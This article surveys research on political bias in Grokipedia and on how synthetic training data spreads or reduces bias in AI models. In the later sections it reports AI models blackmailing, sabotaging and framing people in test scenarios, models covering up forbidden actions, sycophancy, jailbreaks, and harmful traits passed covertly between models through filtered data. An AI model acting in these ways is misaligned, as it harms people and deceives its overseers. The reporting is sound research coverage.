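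*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared 1,394 pairs of articles about people who had served in governments around the world. It used version 0.2 of Grokipedia, in which these articles were less than half as long as before. Four language models rated each article on a five-point scale, from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. On average, the models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's.

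| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek | 84.1% | 89.7% |

Claude's ratings account for more than half of the average difference between the two encyclopedias. Without them, the shares of biased articles would be about 24% for Grokipedia and 18% for Wikipedia. All four judges, including Grok, rated Wikipedia as less biased. Grok's result is surprising because model judges tend to rate their own writing more favourably, but it gave Grokipedia only 62 fewer neutral ratings than Wikipedia.

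Vlahos and colleagues also used experts' scores for the politicians' parties to see which politicians each encyclopedia favoured. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support LGBT equality. Wikipedia's articles were slightly more favourable to politicians from parties that support LGBT equality, and showed no clear tendency on economics.

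The most recent audit, *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026), found a different pattern. It compared American politicians' biographies on Grokipedia and Wikipedia in February 2026 and again in November, with a larger sample of 1,614. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. A biography's lean is the average difference between the two. In February, 89% of Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Democrats' biographies moved right about as often as left, and the average change was close to zero. The November results were nearly the same, despite the apparent rewrite in March.

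For 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, Koch and Posztos related lean to a score $x$ that runs from about −1 for the most liberal to about 1 for the most conservative. Lean rose by 0.210 per unit of this score on Wikipedia and by 0.437 on Grokipedia. The difference between the two encyclopedias is roughly

$$0.067+0.227\,x$$

They conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum instead of favouring a party. However, the stretch is larger on the right. By this formula, a conservative at 0.5 moves right by 0.18, while a liberal at −0.5 moves left by only 0.05. A politician at 0 moves right by 0.07.

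Grokipedia roughly doubles a pattern that was already in Wikipedia, which partly resembles bias amplification. Its general move to the right is harder to explain as amplification.

The two larger audits have different findings about liberals. Vlahos and colleagues found that Grokipedia treats socially liberal politicians less favourably, whereas Koch and Posztos found that biographies of the most liberal Americans read as if a more liberal author had written them. The audits covered politicians from different countries and used different measures. If a biography describes a liberal's positions at length and adds criticism, the classifier could rate it as more liberal and the judges could rate it as less favourable. Among Democrats, the classifier's probabilities for both kinds of author rose by about the same amount.

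*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compared the introductions of 395 pairs of articles and found that Grokipedia mostly kept Wikipedia's narrative structure but presented particular people differently.

### What a fact check leaves open

Koch and Posztos give an example of how an article's slant can change without a false statement. Wikipedia reports that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a bill prohibiting abortion once a heartbeat is detectable. Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier's estimate of the probability that the author supports conservatives rose from almost zero to almost one.

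The added words may well be accurate, and some readers would find them useful. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing someone's position. Musk's method has a similar weakness. Even when evidence settles which statements are true, Grok has to choose which of thousands of true statements are "missing" from a biography, and any political leaning it has can influence the choice.

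Grokipedia's factual accuracy is also mixed. *LLMpedia* found 79.1% of Grokipedia's statements to be true and 1.8% false, compared with 86.0% and 0.8% for the encyclopedia that a model wrote from memory.

### The case for Grokipedia

Musk said at the launch that even version 0.1 was better than Wikipedia, and his supporters can point out that most of the audits use Wikipedia as the baseline. Paoli cites a 2024 report by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, which found that Wikipedia tended to mention prominent left-leaning American politicians more positively than right-leaning ones. If Wikipedia leans left, an encyclopedia to its right may be closer to the centre. Eibl and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since Grokipedia still leaned left on most of their topics.

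Vlahos and colleagues had each judge rate one article at a time, so the ratings did not measure distance from Wikipedia. But they based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's own policy. When they removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed the same, which shows that the wording mattered little. The judges may still have been partial, because all four had probably learned from a great deal of Wikipedia text and may apply its standards without being told to. Vlahos and colleagues did not compare the ratings with those of human readers.

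Most Grokipedia biographies also have no noticeable slant relative to Wikipedia's. Across all 98,013 biographies that Koch and Posztos matched in February, the average change in lean was 0.002, compared with 0.126 for Republican politicians.

Adair would give Grok's writing a D, but still thinks Wikipedia could learn from it. The Wikipedia article about him has no errors, but it dwells on trivial events and contains no criticism of his work. He found that Grok was good at locating details in obscure places and can add balance where an article needs it. Before the launch, Yasseri (2025), in *Grokipedia*, agreed with Musk that Wikipedia is biased, but expected an AI alternative to be at least as biased.

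### Instructions or inherited leanings

Even if Grokipedia is slanted, the slant may not come from what Grok learned from human text. The people who run a model can also instruct it to write in a certain way, and xAI has a history of this. In February 2025, an employee told Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. The company later reversed the change and called it unauthorised.

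The concentration of changes in controversial articles could reflect special instructions for those subjects, or the same instructions everywhere leading to more changes in political articles. Koch and Posztos found no sign of favouritism towards Musk's allies. Articles on Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent money moved right by 0.172, and those on Republicans in similar races without its money moved right by 0.156, a difference well within the margin of error. This is evidence against special treatment for those candidates, but it doesn't rule out a general instruction to correct left-wing bias, which would affect both groups equally.

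Grok's political leaning is also uncertain. Vlahos and colleagues cite one evaluation that places it among the left-leaning majority of language models and another that found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight. If Grok leans left without special instructions, then xAI's instructions or Grok's choice of sources must have pushed Grokipedia to the right, but if it leans right, these may have had little effect.

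An experiment could separate these explanations by having Grok and other models rewrite the same Wikipedia articles, with access to the same sources, under both xAI's instructions and neutral ones. Outside researchers can run only part of this experiment as long as xAI keeps its instructions private.

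## Cases in which synthetic data lowered measured bias

Other developers have been more open than xAI about how they steer their models. They stated in advance what change they wanted, generated data to bring it about, and measured the result. Several lowered a measure of bias this way. A model produced the text or pictures, but people had decided what counted as an improvement.

### Swapping gendered words

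Counterfactual data augmentation takes a sentence such as "The surgeon said he would operate on Monday" and adds a copy with the gender changed, "The surgeon said she would operate on Monday." If 90% of the surgeons in a dataset are men, adding a swapped copy of every sentence makes the split even. Training on the copies alone would reverse the skew, so that only 10% of the surgeons were men. Some developers instead swap each sentence in place with a probability of one half, which evens out the split without enlarging the dataset.

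A simple program with a list of word pairs can swap the gendered words in a text, but it also produces sentences that nobody would write, such as "He is pregnant with his second child." Training on them can make a language model worse at language. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) had a larger model rewrite the swapped sentences to avoid this.

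Context-CDA aims to reduce gender bias in a small language model by training it on altered news commentary. The researchers swapped the gendered words in the commentary, then had Llama-3-8B-Instruct rephrase each sentence with more context so that it read more like ordinary text. They sampled several paraphrases of each result, grouped them by meaning, and calculated how widely the small model spread its probability over the groups. A wide spread suggests that the text is ambiguous to the small model. The researchers discarded the 30% of texts with the widest spread and trained the small model on the rest.

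They measured bias with CrowS-Pairs and with StereoSet, which records how often a model prefers a stereotyped continuation to one that goes against the stereotype. StereoSet also has a language score, the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to a meaningless one. These are the results for two older language models:

| Model | Further training | StereoSet (50 is ideal) | CrowS-Pairs (50 is ideal) | Language score |
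|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 59.95 | 58.01 | 79.87 |
| BERT | Plain swapping | 58.55 | 54.96 | 68.41 |
| BERT | Context-CDA | 57.75 | 53.43 | 78.67 |
| GPT-2 | None | 63.17 | 51.52 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2 | Plain swapping | 57.34 | 50.01 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2 | Context-CDA | 56.13 | 50.76 | 75.25 |

Context-CDA moved GPT-2's stereotype score on StereoSet about half of the way to 50, the unbiased score, but moved BERT's only about a fifth of the way. The added context mainly helped the models keep most of their language ability. Plain swapping lowered BERT's language score by more than 11 points, while Context-CDA lowered it by just over one.

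The difference in bias between the two kinds of swapping was small. BERT originally preferred the stereotyped sentence in 152 of the 262 gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs. Plain swapping reduced this to 144, and Context-CDA to 140. For BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT, the added context began to give better results than plain swapping only after about 75 passes through the data.

The language score matters because a model can also get a perfect bias score by losing its language ability. For comparison, Parihar and colleagues list INLP, an older method that removes gender information from a model's internal representations. With INLP, BERT got a nearly ideal bias score of 49.16 on StereoSet, but its language score was 50.25, about what random guessing would give.

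Two methods that use no synthetic data did better than Context-CDA on a score that combines bias and language ability. Their language scores were also higher than those of the untreated models, which is odd for methods that only suppress bias, so the figures may come from a different set-up.

Parihar and colleagues also trained BERT and GPT-2 on three practical tasks, including matching biographies to professions, and measured bias on each. BERT with Context-CDA was less biased than BERT with plain swapping on only one task, judging sentence similarity. In all the other comparisons, the two methods left the models about equally biased. On three general language tasks, models trained with Context-CDA were as accurate as those trained with plain swapping, or slightly more accurate.

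The effect on GPT-2's word predictions was also modest. The researchers took the 20 gendered words to which GPT-2 gave the highest probability of coming next in a sentence and counted how many were male. The most common result was 7 male and 13 female words before training, and 8 and 12 after either kind of swapping. They describe this as reducing a skew towards male words, although by these counts most of the words were female before training.

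The direction of the correction comes from a human-made list of gendered words and from the decision that men and women should appear equally often, as in the gender-swapped data of Kattamuri and colleagues. Llama supplies only the wording, but it could reintroduce stereotypes through the details it adds, for example by giving the female surgeon children to worry about and the male surgeon a research prize. The filter would not catch this, because it removes text that the small model predicts poorly, and stereotyped text is usually easy to predict.

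### Generating pictures of under-represented patients

In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) used image generators to vary properties that word lists cannot change, such as the skin tone in a photograph of a rash. They worked with microscope images of tissue, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. Their diffusion models learned to produce images for a chosen diagnosis and a chosen property, such as the hospital or a characteristic of the patient. The researchers generated extra images for groups and conditions with few real examples, then trained diagnostic classifiers on both real and generated images.

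The classifiers trained on both real and synthetic images were more accurate for under-represented groups than those trained only on real images. The gains were largest on images from sources absent from the training data, such as other hospitals. Overall performance on such images also improved in all three fields, so the gains in fairness did not make the classifiers less accurate for other patients.

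Synthetic images can help even though the generator learned from the same patients as the classifier. Suppose a dataset has 950 photographs of a skin cancer on light skin and 50 on dark skin. Using each of the 50 photographs 19 times would balance the groups, but it would add only repetitions. A generator trained on the same cancer on light skin and many other conditions on dark skin can combine the two to add 900 different pictures instead.

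By the same reasoning, the method could fail if the cancer looks different on dark skin in a way that the 50 photographs happen not to show. The generator would then probably produce the light-skin version in a darker colour, and the classifier would learn the wrong appearance from hundreds of examples. A developer can only detect this error with real photographs of the cancer on dark skin, which were scarce in the first place.

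Ktena and colleagues used group labels as a guide, as STAR does, but they could also request missing images. They relied on clinical diagnoses and on their own decision about which groups needed more examples.

### Answers written under a stated principle

Developers cannot fix some faults in a model's behaviour by balancing words or groups in its training data. They can instead write down how the model should behave and have it revise its own answers to match.

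Anthropic introduced this method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). A model trained to be helpful, but not to avoid harm, answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The researchers then had it criticise its answer using one of 16 written principles, picked at random, for instance by pointing out anything racist or sexist, and then rewrite the answer. After several rounds, they trained a model on the final versions.

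In a later stage, a model chose the better of two answers according to such principles, and its choices replaced human judgements about harm. People still judged which answers were helpful. Human raters considered the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, and it was less evasive about sensitive questions.

A more recent study used a similar loop against a more unusual inherited error. Anthropic had tested models in fictional dilemmas in 2025. In one, a model with the goal of serving American interests reads company emails and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in such situations.

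Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think that Claude learned this behavior from human text. Its safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. They argue that when Claude faced a dramatic situation in which it could act by itself, it fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave in stories, many of them science fiction. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

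Researchers trained Sonnet 4 on several sets of generated data, then measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime in tests designed to elicit this behavior.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Answers to similar traps in which the model resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of traps, with answers written under extra instructions | 30 million | about 3% |
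| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the thousands of examples in the second row had little effect, even though a language model had checked that every answer resisted the temptation. For the third row, the model answered under extra instructions, such as to be honest or to respect established rules. The researchers removed these instructions before training, so the model saw only the answers. The model resisted the temptation in both sets of answers, but it explained why the action would be wrong more often when it had the instructions.

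In the advice data in the last row, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model advised them on what to do. These conversations set no traps for the model itself. To create the data, the researchers divided Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) into sections. Sonnet 4 wrote a user request related to one section, improved the request, and drafted a reply. It then read the whole exchange alongside that section and rewrote its reply to match the constitution as closely as possible.

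That last rewrite accounted for most of the reduction in misbehavior. Without it, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases, hardly less than the original. Without the step that improved the user's request, the rate rose only to 2%, which was within the margin of error.

Sonnet 4 wrote the data it was trained on, so this is a case of self-generated data that lowered an inherited error. The constitution specified which of the answers Sonnet 4 could already produce it should prefer, and added no facts that Sonnet 4 could not have written down already. When a language model only sorted the answers into good and bad, most of the problem remained. Selecting answers with the scoring model from Claude's ordinary training worked even less well, and Kutasov and colleagues believe that this model was poor at assessing such situations.

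They also tried to change the model's expectations about AIs more directly. They generated documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and trained a model on them before it learned to hold conversations. None of the stories was written to resemble the blackmail test. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The model learned less about what the constitution contains when the same content was written as questions and answers.

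The researchers are unsure what made the stories work. Many of the stories show an AI that sets boundaries or stays calm in a difficult conversation, with a narrator describing its thoughts, but any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked equally well.

### Making two versions of a question agree

Language models tend to agree with the user regardless of the truth, a habit that researchers call sycophancy. Somebody who asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis may get a correct answer, while somebody who adds "I'm pretty sure it does" gets a confirmation. Consistency training uses the model's answer to the neutral question as the training target for the leading one. If $x$ is the neutral question, $h$ the hint, $\pi_0$ the original model and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, the aim is to minimise

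$$-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,h),\qquad y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)$$

This makes the model more likely to give the answer $y$ that it would have given without the hint, and it doesn't require knowing whether $y$ is correct.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tested nine ways of nudging a model towards an answer, including a user's stated opinion and misleading patterns in a prompt's examples. The models usually followed the nudge without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Training against one kind of nudge reduced the biased reasoning it caused by 86% on tasks that were not in the training data. On those tasks, it also reduced biased reasoning from other kinds of nudge by an average of 37%.

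Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, got similar results with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model. They compared training on matching answers with a variant that makes the model's internal activations match. Both methods reduced sycophancy equally well, but training on answers worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a forbidden request in distracting text.

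Irpan and colleagues see an advantage in self-generated data. A fixed set of model answers goes out of date, and training a newer model on answers from an older, weaker one can lower its abilities. Fresh answers from the current model avoid both problems.

This method depends on a small amount of outside information, because somebody has to decide that the user's opinion should not affect the answer. Counterfactual augmentation similarly requires somebody to decide that the choice between "he" and "she" should not matter. Some details should change the answer, such as a user mentioning that she is pregnant when asking about medicines.

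The method also leaves the model's answer to the neutral question unchanged. If that answer already repeats the myth about knuckles, consistency training teaches the model to repeat it whatever the user thinks. Likewise, a model that refers to surgeons as men by default would continue to do so. Consistency training can therefore remove a bias only if it appears in one version of a question and not in another.

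### When generated biographies widened the gaps

These successes should be compared with what happens when developers generate extra data without correcting for bias. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a mix of human-written biographies and biographies the model had generated, with the generated share ranging from zero to 50%. They varied the prompts to introduce different kinds of bias. A neutral prompt did not mention gender, while another described a man and a woman in the same workplace and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one".

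With every type of prompt and at every share, the model became better at recognising men's professions and worse at recognising women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both men and women, but the increase was usually larger for men. Prompts that openly compared two people were among the most harmful.

The neutral prompt gave the most surprising result. In five of the six professions, including software engineer and professor, the model wrote more biographies of women than of men, but training on these biographies lowered its accuracy for women. Having more women in the data was therefore not enough to improve accuracy for them, and what the biographies said about them may have mattered more.

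Li and colleagues also repeated the process over several rounds, each with a new sample of human biographies and an equal share of generated ones. The salary gap kept widening as men's recommended salaries rose and women's fell, and accuracy eventually declined for both. New human data in every round did not prevent this, at least when half the mixture was generated.

The direction of the change depended on the model. Four Qwen models behaved like Llama, and the salary gap was generally wider in the larger ones. But GPT-4o-mini, trained on 89,600 biographies, half of them generated, lowered its salaries for men, raised them for women, and recommended fewer men for jobs. A DeepSeek model also shifted in women's favour. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's earlier fairness training may explain its result. If so, the generated data strengthened whatever tendency the model already had.

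#### Three remedies and where they failed

The simplest of the three remedies that Li and colleagues tried was to put a warning before each generated text that it might contain bias. The warning was the best of the three at restoring accuracy for women on biographies, especially when much of the data was generated. It helped only modestly with hiring recommendations, and only when 5% of the data was generated, and it did little for most cultural biases. In one case, with a small share of biographies that openly compared a man and a woman, the warning may have made the bias worse by drawing more attention to the comparison.

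The researchers also tried to hide the group by replacing names and words such as "Arabic" with a blank, and "he" or "she" with "they". This worked best when only 5% of the data was generated and the bias was explicit. It helped less when more of the data was generated, because a biography can follow a stereotype in its choice of achievements and adjectives as well as in its pronouns. Hiding words can also remove context that the model needs.

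The third remedy changes the training itself. It adds a penalty for the distance between the average real text and the average generated one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\phi]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\phi]\bigr)^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the embedding of a text. The penalty was the most effective remedy for hiring and salaries. With 50% generated data, however, the results for some kinds of bias remained slightly worse than with no generated data. The penalty also failed where real and generated texts were already close together. In the questions about cultural values, for instance, the real and generated versions had nearly the same wording and differed only in the answer, so there was little distance for the penalty to reduce.

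The remedies use different amounts of outside information. The warning doesn't indicate which statements are biased or in which direction, so the model has to infer this from its earlier training. Hiding words requires a list of group terms but doesn't supply a better description of anyone. Only the penalty uses the human texts as a standard, and its success depends on those texts being fair. They were fair in this experiment, since Li and colleagues had chosen them as unbiased data.

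### Religion, caste and race in generated Hindi text

Generated text can be less biased than its human source even when nobody designed it to be. In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) created 540 billion tokens of training text in ten Indian languages for the company Krutrim. Most of it consists of web documents that language models rewrote in styles such as textbook chapters, blog posts and stories.

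To measure bias, the researchers trained word embeddings on the text and tested which words ended up close together. For religion, the test compares Hindu and Muslim terms. If $s(w)$ is how much closer a word $w$ is to a set of positive words than to a set of negative ones, the effect size is

$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{\text{Hindu terms}} s(w)-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{Muslim terms}} s(w)}{\text{standard deviation of } s(w) \text{ over all terms}}$$

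Zero means no difference, and Manoj and colleagues treat scores above 1 as strong stereotyping.

The effect size for religion in Hindi was 1.43 in the web documents and 1.14 in the textbook-style text that models had written from them. However, another sample of textbook-style text in the same study had an effect size of 1.34. If samples of the same kind of text can differ by 0.2, a drop of 0.29 is not very strong evidence that the synthetic text was less biased.

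Much bias remained. In text written as how-to guides, the effect size for religion was 1.73, higher than in the web documents the textbooks were based on. Race bias was above 1 in most styles and reached 1.51 in blog posts. Caste bias ranged from 0.56 to 1.09 and was highest in text written from descriptions of imaginary people. Gender bias was highest in stories, at 1.58. Bias evidently depends a lot on writing style, and the textbooks may have shown less bias than the web documents partly because textbook prose contains fewer insults.

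Manoj and colleagues tried to lower the religious bias further with counter-stereotypes. For each religious term, they replaced about 20 stereotyped passages with generated ones that reversed the association, linking Islam with positive words and Hinduism with negative ones. The effect size fell from 1.34 to 1.29. They consider the approach scalable, but a change this small could be due to chance. Replacing many more passages would eventually bring the test score to zero, even though the text would contain hostile statements about both religions.

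The generated text did little harm to other abilities. The researchers continued training a small Llama model on a mixture that was 30% Indian-language text, either from the web or from BhashaKritika. The two versions scored within about 1.5 points of each other on 14 of 16 tests. On the other two, both in Indian languages, the version trained on generated text scored 4.6 points lower at recognising paraphrases and 3 points lower at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

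All the figures measure bias in the text, not in a language model trained on it. The biographies that Llama wrote for Li and colleagues are a reason not to assume that one predicts the other.

### Whether the gains carry over to other situations

Training data that resembles a test can improve the test score without improving much else. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this with an automated audit, which covers a much wider range of misbehaviour than the three traps. Training directly on traps had cut misbehaviour in the traps to about 1%, but it did not improve the audit results by a comparable amount. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit result, although its training set was the smallest.

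Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained it on generated traps, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the test risky because it removes the bad test results that would warn developers, while much of the misbehavior remains.

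The effect of the generated documents also survived reinforcement learning, which comes later in training and could have overwritten it. The models that had started with the documents stayed ahead. But after this training, a model still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what it thinks itself. It had learned a description of Claude without fully applying it to its own answers.

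OpenAI had less success with a related approach. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 generated documents about AIs that choose the right action. A second copy got the same number of documents about AIs that choose the wrong action, and a third got none. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, and ended up with about the same general abilities.

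On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, though the differences were small. In most tests with ordinary conversations, the copies trained on documents about good AIs and bad AIs scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained without documents. In one test of concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about bad AIs behaved better. When the models acted as agents, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly.

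These results cast some doubt on the idea that a model simply imitates the AIs it reads about. OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents on either kind of AI may make the topic more prominent, so that the model learns good behaviour faster later. But the two studies don't flatly contradict each other, since the documents about good AIs helped on OpenAI's version of the blackmail test. Anthropic's documents also explained a whole set of principles, while OpenAI's described particular choices in invented scenarios.

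In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods and data to reduce ten common faults, including sycophancy and deception. Each agent worked on one fault and tried to improve results on several public benchmarks for it at once. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that there were three benchmarks for privacy violations. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. General abilities stayed largely intact. Methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did less well.

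In December 2026, however, Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on all its new models since Opus 4.5, but Claude and other systems had still attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

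These two assessments may differ because the faults they consider were not equally well understood beforehand. Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had several public benchmarks, so each agent could check whether a method worked on more than one benchmark. Lindsey considers behaviour in situations nobody had thought to test. Social bias includes both kinds of fault. There are many benchmarks for gender stereotypes in English but far fewer for caste stereotypes in Hindi, so a developer who generates data to correct the former has little way of knowing how that data affects the latter.

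## Whether filtering generated text keeps a bias from passing on

A developer can delete biased passages from generated text before training on it. This removes insults and openly stated stereotypes, but it doesn't correct skewed proportions across the whole dataset, because no single passage reveals them. Research on subliminal learning has also found that a model can pick up another model's preference from text unrelated to that preference, which a filter for biased passages could miss.

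### A preference that passed through lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in July 2025, and Nature published their paper in April 2026. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter discarded any of the teacher's answers that contained something other than numbers and separators, according to Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Cloud and colleagues then trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists without the owl instruction. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, according to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*.

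Worked maths solutions and computer code also transmitted preferences. Harmful traits passed on too. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that students became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers after training on numbers from a teacher that gave such answers, even though the researchers had already removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

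Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told the magazine that she suspected the filter had missed some meaningful references to the trait. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers can't identify better than chance which ones are associated with the trait. Two other findings count against her explanation. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the effect, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), so it can't depend only on which numbers the teacher uses. The effect also appeared only when teacher and student were very similar networks, such as two versions of the same base model, whereas an ordinary hint about owls should have worked on other models too.

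### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the two models have to be so similar. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that the teacher's weights have since changed by a small amount $\Delta$. For an input $x$, this changes the teacher's output by about $J(x)\Delta$, where $J(x)$ describes how sensitive the output is to each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

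$$\delta=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\bigr]\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta^{\top}\Delta=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\lVert J(x)\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The last expression measures how far the student's step goes in the teacher's direction. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the two models already give the same outputs on the training inputs. This is true whatever the inputs are about, so a student that learns to write numbers as the teacher does moves towards the teacher in general and picks up whatever made the teacher prefer owls.

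This argument covers only the first training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may not go the same way, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no assigned meaning. The student imitated only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise, and could then recognise 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

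At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction in which training moved the student with the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. The two were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but they agreed slightly in 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the shared part, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student imitated the extra outputs just as well as before. Even very slight agreement can therefore add up to a large effect. Removing the shared part required labelled digits, so a developer would need examples of the trait to block it this way.

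A model that trains on its own output shares its teacher's weights or base model. If training continues from the weights that wrote the text, $\Delta$ is zero, so the text does not move the model towards a different one. However, any bias is already in the weights, and only the filter's choice of passages counteracts it. If the developer returns to an earlier checkpoint, as Proskurina and colleagues did in their restarted runs, $\Delta$ is not zero. A developer who finds that fine-tuning has made a model biased, returns to the version from before fine-tuning, and trains it on the biased model's filtered output could bring the bias back.

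Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured how the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activations on average, and found that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. Adding the student's shift to a model that hadn't been trained on the numbers produced the preference, and undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the preference. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the teacher's shift to the original model never made it name the animal, and students didn't acquire the preference either. Whether a stereotype can spread this way may therefore depend on how the model represents it.

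### Paraphrasing and contradiction

Paraphrasing human text can pass on a teacher model's bias, even though the original text fixes the meaning and unfaithful paraphrases are filtered out. Gisler and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They told a teacher to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and they kept only those above 0.95. Students trained on the paraphrases were more likely to name the animal than students of a teacher without the instruction, by 19 points for dolphins and 11 for eagles. The differences for elephants and wolves were only 2 to 3 points, and the difference for owls could have been due to chance.

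They also had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." Its students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. When a neutral teacher paraphrased the same insults, its students' preference didn't change significantly, so frequent mentions of dolphins alone don't explain the rise.

A faithful paraphrase can therefore carry a preference if the model that writes it holds that preference. This is a problem for remedies that have a model reword counter-stereotyped text, because the model's wording may pass on the bias that the content is meant to counter. Gisler and colleagues note, however, that paraphrasing is a mechanical task that puts little pressure on a model's preferences. Training on arguments against a stereotype could have a stronger effect.

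Having an unrelated model paraphrase the teacher's text might work better. A signal that depends on the order of the numbers should not easily survive another model's rewording. But Gisler and colleagues did not test this, and the paraphrasing model would add its own tendencies to the text.

### How the training method changes the result

Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artifact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that saves compute by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The rank sets the size of the add-on. In their experiments, preferences transferred best at medium ranks, and not at all when the researchers trained all the weights.

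The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student chose wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% when it had no system prompt. Nief and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect is fragile. A developer who tests a model under a different system prompt could also miss a bias that users will see.

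Five months later, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) overturned part of this conclusion. Small add-ons need a higher learning rate, and Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for all of them. With a suitable rate for each, the smallest add-ons transmitted the preference best. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights transmitted the preference strongly too. These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers reported each set-up at the learning rate that gave the strongest effect.

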